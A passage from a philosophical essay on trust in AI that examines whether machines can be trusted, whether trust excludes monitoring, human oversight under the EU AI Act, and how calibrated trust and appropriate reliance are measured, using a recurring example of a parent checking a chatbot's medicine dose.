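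Viehoff doubts that the two kinds of account are so easily compatible, because they imply opposite conclusions about the same cases. Baier held that Kant's neighbours did not trust him, but on Nguyen's account they did once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. It seems better to accept that "trust" has two senses here than to insist that one conclusion is wrong, provided that writers say which sense they mean.

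Nguyen's sense of trust applies easily to chatbots. A parent who reads a dose on the screen and fills the syringe without questioning it trusts the chatbot in this sense, whatever the parent believes about its motives. Nguyen also describes a technological kind of gullibility, which is being too quick to build new devices and services into how one thinks and acts. The risk is greater with software than with rope, because a company can change a search engine or a chatbot without its users noticing.

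### Giving a machine discretion

Philip Nickel's account is closer to the sceptics' view. As Viehoff describes it, a person trusts a system when they give it discretion over something that matters to them because they expect that it will do its job and also that it ought to. This "ought" comes from the system's purpose, just as a smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke. Suppose a hospital doctor who used to judge for herself which patients were likely to be readmitted now goes mainly by a software risk score. She trusts the software if she leaves the question to it because she expects the score to be good and thinks a tool with this purpose should be, but not if she uses it only because she has no other option.

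On Nickel's account, the software has no moral obligations, but the people who designed it and put it into the hospital are obliged to the doctor to make sure it does what they led her to expect. This avoids one of Ryan's main worries, that talk of trusting AI lets companies escape responsibility. But Viehoff argues that if your phone fails and your sense of betrayal is properly directed at the engineer, you seem to have been trusting the engineer all along, not the phone.

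### The case for being able to distrust machines

Viehoff asks which concept of trust would be most useful to have. He compares accounts that limit trust to agents with those that extend it to objects, using four tests: whether an account separates trust from reliance, whether it explains why people act and cooperate as they do, whether it makes sense of feelings of betrayal, and whether it explains distrust. He finds that neither kind of account is clearly better. The accounts limited to agents help people decide whom they can motivate, while Nguyen's helps them decide when to stop checking, and both are worth knowing. It would not much matter which concept people chose if everyone understood which one was in use.

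When people speak of trusting software, they may carry over associations from trust between people. Al worries that the language of trust suggests developers share responsibility with the system, or have none. Viehoff thinks critics overstate this risk. He cites a study by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to support the claim that people who judge AI in terms of trust are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible.

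Viehoff's main reply is that the sceptics have overlooked distrust. If trusting a chatbot is a mistake, so is distrusting it, and a dissatisfied user can only decide not to rely on it. He thinks this is a serious loss when large companies, whose aims may differ from their users', supply technology that people barely understand and sometimes have to use. He thinks people need the vigilance, and even the anger, that distrust brings.

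He also suggests that distrust could improve the technology. Philosophers call trust "therapeutic" when someone extends it to a person who has not yet earned it, hoping that the person will live up to it. Publicly distrusting a product might work similarly, by showing its makers that people expect more from it than usefulness.

Viehoff is right that the sceptics have said too little about distrust, but he exaggerates what they would have to give up. People who refuse to say they distrust a chatbot can still call it unreliable, check everything it says, and demand that a regulator withdraw it. They can also distrust the company behind it, which has interests and makes promises. Anger at the chatbot may draw attention away from the company, which is the same problem that Al and Ryan see in trust. Viehoff accepts that the balance of good and bad effects is partly an empirical question. He also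 notes a drawback of concepts like Nguyen's. If everyone adopted one, "I distrust this chatbot" would mean only that the speaker keeps questioning it, and would no longer convey that anyone had fallen short. This gives him some reason to favour a middle position such as Nickel's.

### Doing without moral trust

Dorsch and Deroy side with the sceptics and ask what we would gain if the sceptics were wrong. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score of up to 20. An investigation is mandatory above a certain threshold, and below it a staff member called the screener decides. The screener needs to follow the score when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. The score is sometimes predictably wrong. It tends to rise with the number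 of allegations, for example, so parents in a custody battle who keep reporting each other can make a case look more severe than it is.

Dorsch and Deroy argue that replacing the tool with a morally perfect person would not help the screener tell good scores from bad ones, because that person might know little about what predicts child abuse. A machine with emotions would not help either. If it reported that it had given a case 15 out of 20 because of fear rather than sadness, the screener would still have to find out what was frightening about the case. An explanation of the score would help, but software can provide one without having morals.

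They do think moral trust is useful between people. If you let your partner cut your hair for the first time, you have no evidence of their skill, so you count on them to be careful because they care how you would feel. Developers can test a system like the screening tool against known outcomes, so its users shouldn't need moral trust to make up for missing evidence.

Dorsch and Deroy therefore want such systems to report how reliable they are. They cite experiments in which this information helped people adjust their reliance. One measure they propose is the F1-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag) with recall (the share of true cases that it flagged):

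F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1-score of 0.72. This number describes the system's performance over a whole set of cases, so a screener cannot use it to decide which scores to doubt. For that, the screener needs a separate probability for each case. Dorsch and Deroy give the example of a system that is 80 percent confident, as opposed to 20 percent confident, in a score of 18 for one case. They note that some kinds of model already produce such probabilities.

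Their argument works well for how a screener should use a particular score, but it is harder to apply to chatbots. Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to systems trained on data with known right answers, and people ask chatbots many questions for which nobody has measured the error rate. A user with such a question has no record to go on, much like someone getting a first haircut, but also has no caring partner to make up for its absence.

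Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also starts from reliance but keeps the word "trust". He argues that the usual definition of trust as reliance plus something extra has led to decades of counterexamples and no agreement, even about trust in people. He proposes treating trust as a measure of how someone relies. On this view, anyone who relies on a system also trusts it to some degree.

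Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and so do his colleagues. But Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has an engineer build him a special interface. His reliance is as appropriate as theirs but far less efficient, and Ferrario says Bob trusts the system less than they do. In the model Ferrario adopts, trust goes up as a person puts less effort into checking and as they expect to gain more, which depends partly on their confidence in the system. Reliance should also be calibrated, meaning that it should be based on what the system can actually do.

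This gives researchers something to measure without first agreeing on what trust is. They could, for instance, add an explanation feature to Bob's system and see whether he makes better decisions with less checking over time. Under this definition, however, even a parent who has serious misgivings but gives the dose a chatbot recommends trusts it a little. Ferrario also defines trust in a way that leaves out what the sceptics care about, rather than refuting them. He more or less admits this when he predicts that some scholars will always model trust in AI on trust between people.

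### Trusting the makers

Perhaps people who say they trust a chatbot really trust the company behind it. Nguyen reports a similar suggestion from Sanford Goldberg, that someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone is holding its makers to account. This would explain how software can seem to let people down, since companies do have commitments.

Nguyen gives two reasons why trust in an object is often more than trust in its maker. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, and the manufacturer's good intentions are no evidence of that. The makers of machine-learning systems often do not fully understand how their products work, so even an honest and careful company cannot vouch for every answer. Things that nobody designed are a further problem for the idea that trusting an object means trusting its maker, since an earthquake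 survivor may have trusted the ground, which has no maker.

Nickel's account allows for trust in both the software and its makers. On his view, a doctor trusts the makers through the software, even if she never learns their names. He compares her to someone in quarantine who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several. The comparison shows that people can trust strangers they never meet, but not that trust in the makers and trust in the software always go together, since good engineers sometimes build a bad system.

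The two kinds of trust are relevant to different questions. To decide whether to follow a score, a screener needs to know how often such scores are right. But the Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in the long run, which is not quite the same as whether a child is in danger. The developers chose what the tool should predict, and its accuracy cannot show that they chose well. Users also depend on the makers to report error rates honestly, announce changes, and not use the system for undisclosed purposes. A hospital might, for example, use a diagnostic tool to rank its doctors without telling them. Commitments and motives matter in all of these cases, so the ordinary concept of trust applies even by the sceptics' standards.

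Whether the public should trust the makers is a separate question. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues criticise governments and technology companies for trying to close a "public trust deficit" in medical AI. They argue that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the relationship between the public and this technology. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further and says that nobody should trust AI, because proper oversight of its makers would make trust unnecessary. Oversight would at least reduce the need for trust, although the public would then have to trust the overseers.

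### What depends on the answer

The dispute makes little difference to who is to blame. Ryan, Al, Nickel, and Dorsch and Deroy all hold people responsible for what current AI systems do, and Nguyen does not morally blame objects. If a company advertises a chatbot to parents as a source of medicine doses and the chatbot gives a wrong dose, each of them can say that the parents have a complaint against the company. They disagree about whether calling the chatbot "trustworthy" makes the public or the courts less likely to recognize that complaint, which philosophical argument alone can't settle.

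The distinction matters more in design. In 2018 Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang advised developers that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet would help people form initial trust in it. If trust involves believing in the other party's goodwill, this advice encourages a false belief. On Nguyen's account, there is also a risk that users may stop questioning a friendly system before they have any evidence that it is good. Dorsch and Deroy would have developers focus on showing how likely each answer is to be right.

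For a parent holding a syringe, the disagreement is mostly about words. If the parent uses the chatbot's figure without a second thought, Ryan would call that unquestioning reliance, Nguyen would call it trust, and Ferrario would call it a great deal of trust. All three descriptions fit the same behaviour, and the parent can't learn from any of them whether the figure is right.

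## Does trusting an adviser rule out checking it?

Suppose the parent with the syringe reads the chatbot's figure and then checks it against the leaflet. It would be odd to say that this parent fully trusts the chatbot about doses. Many philosophers think that, more generally, trusting someone with a task excludes monitoring them, which means watching or checking their performance while relying on them. This claim, called the incompatibility thesis, matters in practice because governments and companies often want people both to trust an AI system and to keep checking it.

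### Why watching seems to exclude trusting

In an example from Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend, parents go out for the evening and watch their babysitter over a remote video feed. Most people would deny that these parents trust the sitter. *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* (Gordon, 2022) collects similar cases, such as a person who double-checks all their accountant's calculations, and a parent who claims to trust a child to stop using the computer at midnight but installs an app that logs the hours of use.

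Russell Hardin's explanation is that trusting someone means accepting the risk that they will abuse the discretion you give them. Parents who watch the sitter on camera all evening are trying to remove that risk. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger view, that someone you monitor can disappoint you but cannot betray you. This seems wrong, because a camera shows the parents what the sitter does but doesn't prevent it. If she walks out while they watch from a restaurant an hour away, she has betrayed them. Monitoring removes vulnerability only if the person watching can step in soon enough.

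Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone instead hold that trust is opposed to control and that monitoring someone is a way of controlling them. This fits a sitter who knows about the camera and behaves accordingly, but it fits a hidden camera less well. Castelfranchi and Falcone also limit the opposition to trust in the other party's own willingness and competence. They think control can make up for a shortage of such trust, making a person confident enough to hand over the task.

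Arnon Keren holds that reasons to trust someone are also reasons against monitoring them closely or continuing to weigh the evidence that they are trustworthy. This explains why parents who spend the evening rereading the babysitter's references don't seem to trust her. The appeals to risk and control don't explain this, because rereading the references neither controls her nor makes the child any safer. Paul Faulkner, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly observes that you don't really trust someone to do something if you only believe they will do it when you have evidence that they will. Keren's view allows the parents to have read the references before they hired her, but once they trust her, they treat the matter as settled. This is close to Nguyen's idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude.

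Few philosophers think that a single check destroys trust. Partha Dasgupta holds that monitoring conflicts with trust only above some threshold, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that trust declines with further monitoring only after a certain point. Nobody has said where the threshold lies. A parent presumably crosses it by phoning the sitter every ten minutes, but not by phoning once to ask whether the child is asleep.

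### Does checking wear trust away?

Gordon points out that philosophers who say monitoring "undermines" trust may mean either of two things. The first, which she calls the strong tension thesis, is a claim about what trust is: if A monitors B with respect to a task at a certain time, A is thereby not trusting B with that task at that time. The second, the moderate tension thesis, is that monitoring erodes trust relationships, including possible future ones. Baier's remark that trust is "a fragile plant" which may not survive having its roots inspected could support either thesis.

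Gordon's first counterexample targets the moderate thesis. You trust a very reliable relative with a task that takes some time, and halfway through you happen to be where you can't avoid seeing them do it. Seeing them makes no difference to your trust if you feel no suspicion, but your trust may well suffer if you become suspicious and start watching for mistakes. She therefore limits the thesis to monitoring that expresses an intention to reduce risk.

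She then argues that even the revised thesis is false. In her example, Sam and Alice have been a couple for ten years when Sam accidentally sends Alice a message meant for someone else, and she discovers that he has been having an affair. Alice agrees to give the relationship a chance if he ends the affair. She has just learned that he lies, so his promises are weak evidence, and she needs evidence that doesn't depend on his word.

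Therapists who treat couples after an affair often recommend some monitoring for this reason. Shirley Glass, whose work Gordon cites, wrote that "the antidote is openness, accountability, and honesty". In one of Glass's cases, the unfaithful partner kept his receipts and hotel bills and invited his partner to sit beside him with a book while he used the computer. Katherine Hertlein and colleagues advise therapists to tell couples that it is normal to want to check and to dislike being checked on. They recommend a time limit because one partner could otherwise end up watching the other permanently. Glass called gradually reducing the monitoring "lengthening the string".

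The betrayal may have happened in an earlier relationship. In another of Gordon's cases, Margot has been dating Aiguo for a couple of months and has no complaint about him. But her last partner disappeared with a large sum of her money, and when Aiguo offers to pay for a weekend trip, she finds it hard to believe that he will. Believing him may become easier after she has spent some time checking that he does what he says. Gordon also describes Francesca, a CIA recruit with an impeccable record, whom an experienced colleague shadows until it is clear that she is alert and competent. There has been no betrayal in this case, but the work is dangerous, so the agency needs more evidence than usual before it trusts her to work alone.

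These cases refute the claim that monitoring always erodes trust. Gordon makes the stronger claim that monitoring is plausibly indispensable to rebuilding trust after an affair, but her evidence is weaker. It is mainly clinical advice and case studies, which can't show how the same couples would have done without monitoring. Hertlein and colleagues also say that trust is built when a partner becomes reliable and predictable. A follower of Baier could accept their whole account and reply that the receipts restored Alice's ability to predict Sam, which is reliance, and that she trusts him again only when she counts on his goodwill.

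### Can anyone trust and check at the same time?

The strong thesis is harder to refute, because monitoring can lead to trust without coinciding with it. Perhaps the affair destroyed all of Alice's trust, and she regained it only after she had stopped checking. Gordon admits that this reading is consistent with the strong thesis. But she thinks it is at least as plausible that Alice never lost all her trust, and kept the relationship going partly because she still had some. On this second reading, when Sam says he is coming straight home, Alice trusts him to some degree and also checks where he is.

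Gordon suggests that Alice differs from the parents with the camera because her monitoring also expresses an intention to restore trust. This doesn't seem to be the right difference. Suppose the parents install the camera for a week, hoping to become confident in the new sitter and then take it down. They now have the same further intention as Alice, but it would still be natural to say that they don't trust the sitter yet. An intention to build trust may explain why checking is less damaging in the long run, but it doesn't show that trust already exists.

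A better argument for Gordon's reading is based on what Alice would do if she couldn't check. If Sam's phone goes dead one evening and she carries on cooking, she was relying on something besides the phone, but if she drives to his office, she probably wasn't. A person can also be somewhere in between, slightly anxious but willing to wait. Gordon's counterexample therefore succeeds against the strong thesis if trust comes in degrees, as it seems to. It does not show that anyone can trust completely while checking, so Nguyen or Keren could still say that full trust excludes checking.

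Philosopher J. Adam Carter distinguishes precautions meant to reduce the risk that someone will let you down from those that reduce only the harm if they do. If you lend your car to a teenager for a summer job, following them to work in another car is the first kind, and buying extra insurance is the second. Carter holds that the second kind, a form of contingency planning, is compatible with trust. *Trust and Contingency Plans* disputes this for some relationships. It argues that a person who makes such a plan fails to see their partner as sincerely engaged, and treats their own flourishing as separate from the partner's. The objection is persuasive for someone who secretly saves up for a divorce, but less so for car insurance, since careful drivers also have accidents.

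Carter's general account of trust in *A Telic Theory of Trust* offers another explanation of what is wrong with following the car. He treats trusting as a performance with an aim, like an archer's shot. Trust fails if the other party doesn't take care of the task as entrusted. To trust well, the truster must also succeed through competence at trusting. If a sitter behaves only because she has noticed the camera, the child is safe, but the parents can't credit this to their good judgment of her. On this account, monitoring that changes what the other party does is a bigger problem for trust than monitoring that only records it.

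### Trust as reliance with little monitoring

If trust comes in degrees, the incompatibility thesis can too. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed a model of this kind in *In AI we trust incrementally* and applied it to both people and AI. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi call the underlying idea "trust as anti-monitoring". A person trusts a system to the extent that they are willing to rely on it, with positive expectations, while monitoring it little or not at all. This definition doesn't require goodwill or commitment, so software can be trusted in the same sense as a colleague.

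The model has three forms of trust. Simple trust is the willingness to rely on a system with little or no monitoring, for whatever reason. Reflective trust is the belief that the system is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines the two, so that the person monitors the system less because they believe it is trustworthy. A doctor who believes that a diagnostic system is excellent but rechecks every scan has reflective trust without simple trust. Her colleague, who signs off whatever the system produces and has never thought about whether it is any good, has only simple trust. If the doctor compares the system's diagnoses with her own for several months, finds that they agree, and starts to recheck only the unusual scans, her trust becomes paradigmatic.

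Ferrario and Loi use this account to question the common claim that explaining an AI system's outputs makes people trust it. They accept the claim only if the explanation helps to justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and the user monitors the system less as a result. But a doctor who reads an explanation of each diagnosis is spending time and attention checking it. As Baltes and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations cannot directly contribute to trust, because using them is a form of monitoring. Explanations may still lead to better diagnoses, which matters more to the patient. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ferrario and Loi also doubt that doctors are yet justified in relying on medical AI without monitoring it, even if it can explain its outputs.

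The graded account handles most of the earlier examples well. The parents at the restaurant trust the sitter very little, Alice trusts Sam more each month as she checks less, and the parent who compares one dose in ten with the leaflet trusts the chatbot a good deal. The account has more trouble with people who check, or fail to check, for reasons unrelated to the other party. Two airline pilots read a checklist to each other before every take-off because the airline requires it, which doesn't suggest that they distrust each other. An overworked doctor may skip the check because forty patients are waiting. The requirement of positive expectations partly deals with the doctor's case, since the doctor may have none. To handle the pilots, the account would have to count only the monitoring they would do if it were up to them.

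Human-factors researchers mostly avoid the problem because trust, as they define it, does not exclude monitoring. Baltes and colleagues note that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition explicitly separates trust from monitoring. A researcher who uses it can ask people how much they trust a system, separately record how often they check it, and measure how the two are related. By contrast, under the graded account, a finding that people who trust a system more also check it less would be partly true by definition.

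### What changes when the adviser is a machine

Several arguments for the incompatibility thesis depend on how people respond to being watched. A sitter who finds the camera may feel insulted and care less about doing the job well. A teenager whose parent follows behind has less reason to live up to the trust. A chatbot doesn't react in these ways when a user checks its answer against a leaflet. The user also doesn't owe it the loyalty that might be a reason to stop weighing evidence about a friend. The argument in *Trust and Contingency Plans* doesn't apply either, because a chatbot has no sincere engagement for the user to overlook.

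Whether checking erodes trust in a machine therefore depends mostly on what the checks find. A parent whose checks keep coming out right will probably trust the chatbot more, and should. If a check turns up a wrong dose, the parent will trust it less, and rightly, because there was less reason to trust it than the parent had supposed. The moderate thesis thus describes poorly how people should deal with software. The incompatibility thesis is right only that a person who is checking an answer is not, at that moment, taking it on trust, a point on which Nguyen and the graded account agree.

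Trust may also lead people to monitor a system less. In the abstract of a 2025 article in *AI and Society*, reproduced in OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, philosopher Giacomo Zanotti warns that trust "might lead to unmonitored reliance" on systems whose risks are considerable and often largely unknown. This claim is weaker than the claim that trust and monitoring cannot coexist. It is also easier to defend, since it would be true even if many users both trusted a system and monitored it. OwnYourAI, a consultancy, goes further in its commentary, saying that trust often reduces monitoring and that reduced monitoring is incompatible with the continuous assessment trustworthy AI needs.

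### Trust and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, shows how the two aims can conflict. One of its purposes, stated in Article 1, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". *Beyond Trustworthy AI* observes that this ambition inevitably involves trust itself. People are more likely to take up a technology they trust, and the expert group whose 2019 guidelines influenced the Act wanted them to trust AI.

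Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, medical devices and border control. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, "duly monitor its operation", interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks and to the system's autonomy.

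The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. On the graded account of trust, this rule allows the people verifying a match almost no trust in the system.

A policymaker who wants both trust and oversight therefore faces a dilemma. If the overseer of a hiring system comes to trust it fully, she will stop questioning its rankings, and the oversight fails. If she keeps questioning them, the policy has not produced full trust. Under Gordon's revised strong thesis, she could trust the system fully and still check it purely as a legal duty, as the pilots do with their checklist, because the thesis covers only monitoring that expresses the truster's own intention to reduce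 risk. But someone who ticks a box beside each ranking without ever wondering whether it is wrong is unlikely to notice when it is. The Act requires a person who is alert to mistakes, and full trust seems to exclude that alertness.

The Act calls for trustworthy systems but doesn't require anyone to trust them. Since a system can be trustworthy while someone checks it, the conflict between trust and checking is less severe than it seems. The difficulty arises when officials or companies treat public trust as a measure of success, or expect the same person to both trust a system and check it.

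### Giving up trust as a goal

Zanotti proposes that designers and regulators aim for trustworthiness and stop trying to cultivate trust. He argues that trust depends on many non-rational influences that may have little to do with how good a system is, and that some common ways of increasing it are ethically questionable. OwnYourAI's commentary gives the example of human-like design, which can make a system seem more trustworthy without improving it. Zanotti and three colleagues had earlier defended the phrase "trustworthy AI" in *Keep Trusting*. Defending the phrase is consistent with objecting to campaigns for trust.

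Dropping trust as a goal removes the contradiction from the policy, and nothing in Article 14 would have to change. But it can't stop people from trusting these systems. If trust is as sensitive to irrelevant influences as Zanotti says, an overseer who has seen a system get two hundred cases right in a friendly voice may come to trust it whatever the regulator's goal is. At least nobody would be paid to make this more likely.

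### Checking at intervals

The strong thesis concerns a particular task at a particular time, so an overseer could check some cases and trust the system with the rest. This resembles what therapists recommend to couples and what the CIA does with Francesca. It also fits the graded account, under which someone who checks one case in ten trusts the system quite a lot. Nguyen might object that a person who plans to check again next week has not really stopped questioning the system. But a climber who inspects a rope every month can stop thinking about it during the climb.

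Occasional checks are better at detecting a bad system than at catching individual mistakes. Suppose a system's error rate is *p* and the overseer checks *n* answers chosen at random. The chance that she finds at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an update raises the error rate to 5 percent, she needs to check 59 answers to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error. If she checks one answer in ten, the system will have produced 590 answers by then, and about 27 of the 531 she did not check will have been wrong. That many errors may be acceptable in a tool that sorts letters, but would not be in one that sets doses.

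Couples can also check less over time. Alice checks Sam less as the months pass because she is learning about someone whose character is fairly stable. Users of software can't safely do the same, because checks on a chatbot go out of date as soon as its maker replaces the model. An overseer who relies on occasional checks should therefore return to frequent ones after every substantial update, which requires the company to announce its updates.

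### Trusting the process that does the checking

Many people who work with AI seem to trust the checks and processes around it rather than the AI itself. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners in several industries. One, who works in enterprise modernisation, said, "I don't trust AI at all." For him, trustworthiness comes from human validation, risk assessment and "quality gates", which are checks that work must pass before it goes further. A practitioner in retail banking likewise described trustworthiness as a property of a process that performs as planned and that others can audit.

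In a philosophical account of medical AI, Ferrario and Loi separate the doctor's trust in an AI system from the public's trust in the doctor and the system together, which they call the AI-user dyad. Patients can rely on the pair without monitoring it, partly because the doctor monitors the system. This resolves what they call an apparent paradox, that to trust AI "we must trust AI users not to trust AI completely". If an explanation of the system helps the doctor catch errors, it makes the pair more reliable, and so can justify the patient's trust even though it doesn't increase the doctor's.

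This is the best of the three solutions for the systems that Article 14 covers, because it assigns the trust and the checking to different people. It also fits what outsiders need. Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that proving a system correct before its release is not enough, because people later make mistakes, break rules or cheat, and devices malfunction. They propose "continuous trust", which outsiders can maintain throughout a system's operation, and illustrate it with a company's refund department. A customer waiting for a refund is unlikely to trust the department less because someone audits it. If the department has been caught cheating, only an audit may bring the customer back. *Monitoring and Institutional Trust Repair* (2026) argues more generally that some kinds of monitoring are especially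 promising for repairing trust in institutions after an abuse of power.

Patients must still rely on a checker they don't monitor, but the same is true of drug safety and bridge inspections. A more serious problem is that the patient can't see whether the doctor is still checking the machine. If the doctor has gradually stopped, the patient goes on trusting them both while in fact relying on the machine alone. A hospital could detect this by occasionally inserting a scan with a known wrong diagnosis and seeing whether the doctor notices.

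The parent at home has no such arrangement to trust. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, so no one has the job of overseeing its answer about paracetamol. That leaves only the parent to check the chatbot's figure against the leaflet before the child takes the medicine.

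## What does it mean for trust to be calibrated?

Human-factors researchers call trust calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. If a chatbot is nearly always right about medicine doses, a parent who compares every figure with the leaflet is mostly wasting effort, but if it is often wrong, skipping the leaflet is dangerous. Trust that is too high is called overtrust. Lee and See call the opposite error distrust, but "undertrust" is a better word because a user who underrates a good chatbot may not be wary of it.

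### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits a system. One of them, calibration, is whether the level of trust matches how well the system performs. If a nurse expects a chatbot to get 80 percent of doses right, and it does, her trust is calibrated. If it gets only 60 percent right, she overtrusts it.

Resolution is how sensitive trust is to differences in capability. Suppose the nurse uses three chatbots that get 62, 80 and 98 percent of doses right, and she expects them to get 78, 80 and 82 percent right. Her average expectation is correct, but she trusts the worst chatbot almost as much as the best.

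Specificity is whether people trust the right part of a system (functional specificity) or trust it at the right moment (temporal specificity). Operators can achieve functional specificity. In experiments on simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Functional specificity is probably harder to achieve with a chatbot, which answers every question in the same window and tone.

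Temporal specificity depends on how quickly trust adjusts. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation described the changes in operators' trust fairly well, and accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in their patterns of reliance. The simplest equation of this type is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

Here *T* is the current level of trust, *C* is the level at which trust would settle if the system kept performing as it does now, and *τ* is a time constant. After a time *τ*, trust has moved about 63 percent of the way from its starting level to *C*. If *τ* is ten shifts for our nurse, and an update makes the chatbot's arithmetic unreliable, she will still have more than a third of her excess trust ten shifts later.

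Calibration is hard to measure because trust and capability have different units. If the nurse rates her trust at 5 out of 7, nobody can say which error rate would make that the correct rating. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers and found that researchers most often checked only whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People can pass this test while overtrusting both. Other researchers correlated people's trust with the system's changing reliability, but someone who overreacts to every change can still produce a high correlation.

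A third group, 18 papers, compared what people did with the ideal behaviour. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images a participant should delegate. This method avoids the problem of units, but a participant who delegated too many may have wanted less work rather than trusted the aid too much.

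### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. Performance is what the system does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified as reasons for trusting a person. The designers' purpose takes the place of benevolence because a machine has none.

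The nurse could have information of all three kinds. She may have seen the chatbot get thirty doses right (performance). She may know that it looks each drug up in a hospital database instead of producing a figure from its training (process). And she may have read that the company built it for general conversation and advises against using it for prescriptions (purpose). She can use each kind to make guesses about the others. If the chatbot does consult the database, its record on common drugs is better evidence of how it will do on rare ones. Trust based on only one kind tends to be fragile, so a nurse who knows only about the thirty doses may lose confidence at the first mistake.

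Between people, trust often starts with performance and only later extends to motives. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found the opposite order with automation. The operators in their study had read a description of what the system was for, and trusted it because of that description before they had seen much of its performance. Many people are in a similar position when they first open a chatbot.

People's impressions of a system may have little to do with this information. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes how people infer a system's trustworthiness from limited and sometimes irrelevant cues.

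Everett and colleagues also point out that people care about more than performance. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, yet people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. If calibration means matching trust to capability, these people are badly calibrated, but they may not be mistaken. Calibration in this sense is a standard for trust in a system's performance, and people may have other good reasons to withhold trust.

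### Why reported trust and reliance diverge

Trust affects reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Everett and colleagues describe mismatches in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the stakes are too high. Others say they distrust it but follow its advice anyway. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either.

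*Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a 2026 study of students, found the same mismatch between trust and reliance in interviews and think-aloud sessions. The students relied heavily on AI but criticised it for hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They relied less on human experts, even though they trusted them more. The study attributes this partly to social barriers that make it harder to ask an expert than a chatbot.

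Trust ratings still predict reliance to some extent. In an experiment on fact-checking with AI, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust and how often they followed the AI's advice, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in reliance. Participants who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

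Much of the remaining variation may come from people's confidence in their own skill. Lee and See cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were more confident in themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Operators also sometimes accept worse results for a while to learn how a machine behaves, and their reliance then reflects curiosity more than trust.

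### Measuring reliance directly

Because trust ratings do not reliably predict behaviour, many researchers record what people do with advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two simple measures, each used in eight of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice.

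Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, and a person can agree with advice without relying on it. If the nurse works out 100 doses herself, finds that the chatbot agrees on 90, and ignores it on the other ten, her agreement fraction is 90 percent even though the chatbot changed none of her doses. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also measured accuracy on just the cases where the participant and the system had initially disagreed.

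Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, went further and separated these disagreements by who was right. The person first answers alone, then sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers calculate two rates:

- **Correct reliance on the adviser:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the adviser was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance.
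- **Correct self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the adviser was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer. They call this relative self-reliance.

Suppose the nurse and the chatbot disagree about 100 doses, and the chatbot is right in 60 cases and the nurse in the other 40. She switches to the chatbot's figure in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right, and in 20 of the 40 where it is wrong. She ends up with 65 right answers, 45 from switching and 20 from keeping her own figure.

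The nurse switched to the chatbot's answer in 65 of the 100 cases. If she had switched in 65 cases chosen at random, she could expect to gain 39 of the chatbot's 60 right answers (65 percent) and keep 14 of her own 40 (35 percent), for a total of 53 right answers.

| What the nurse does | Correct reliance on the adviser | Correct self-reliance | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches in 45 of 60 and 20 of 40 | 75% | 50% | 65 |
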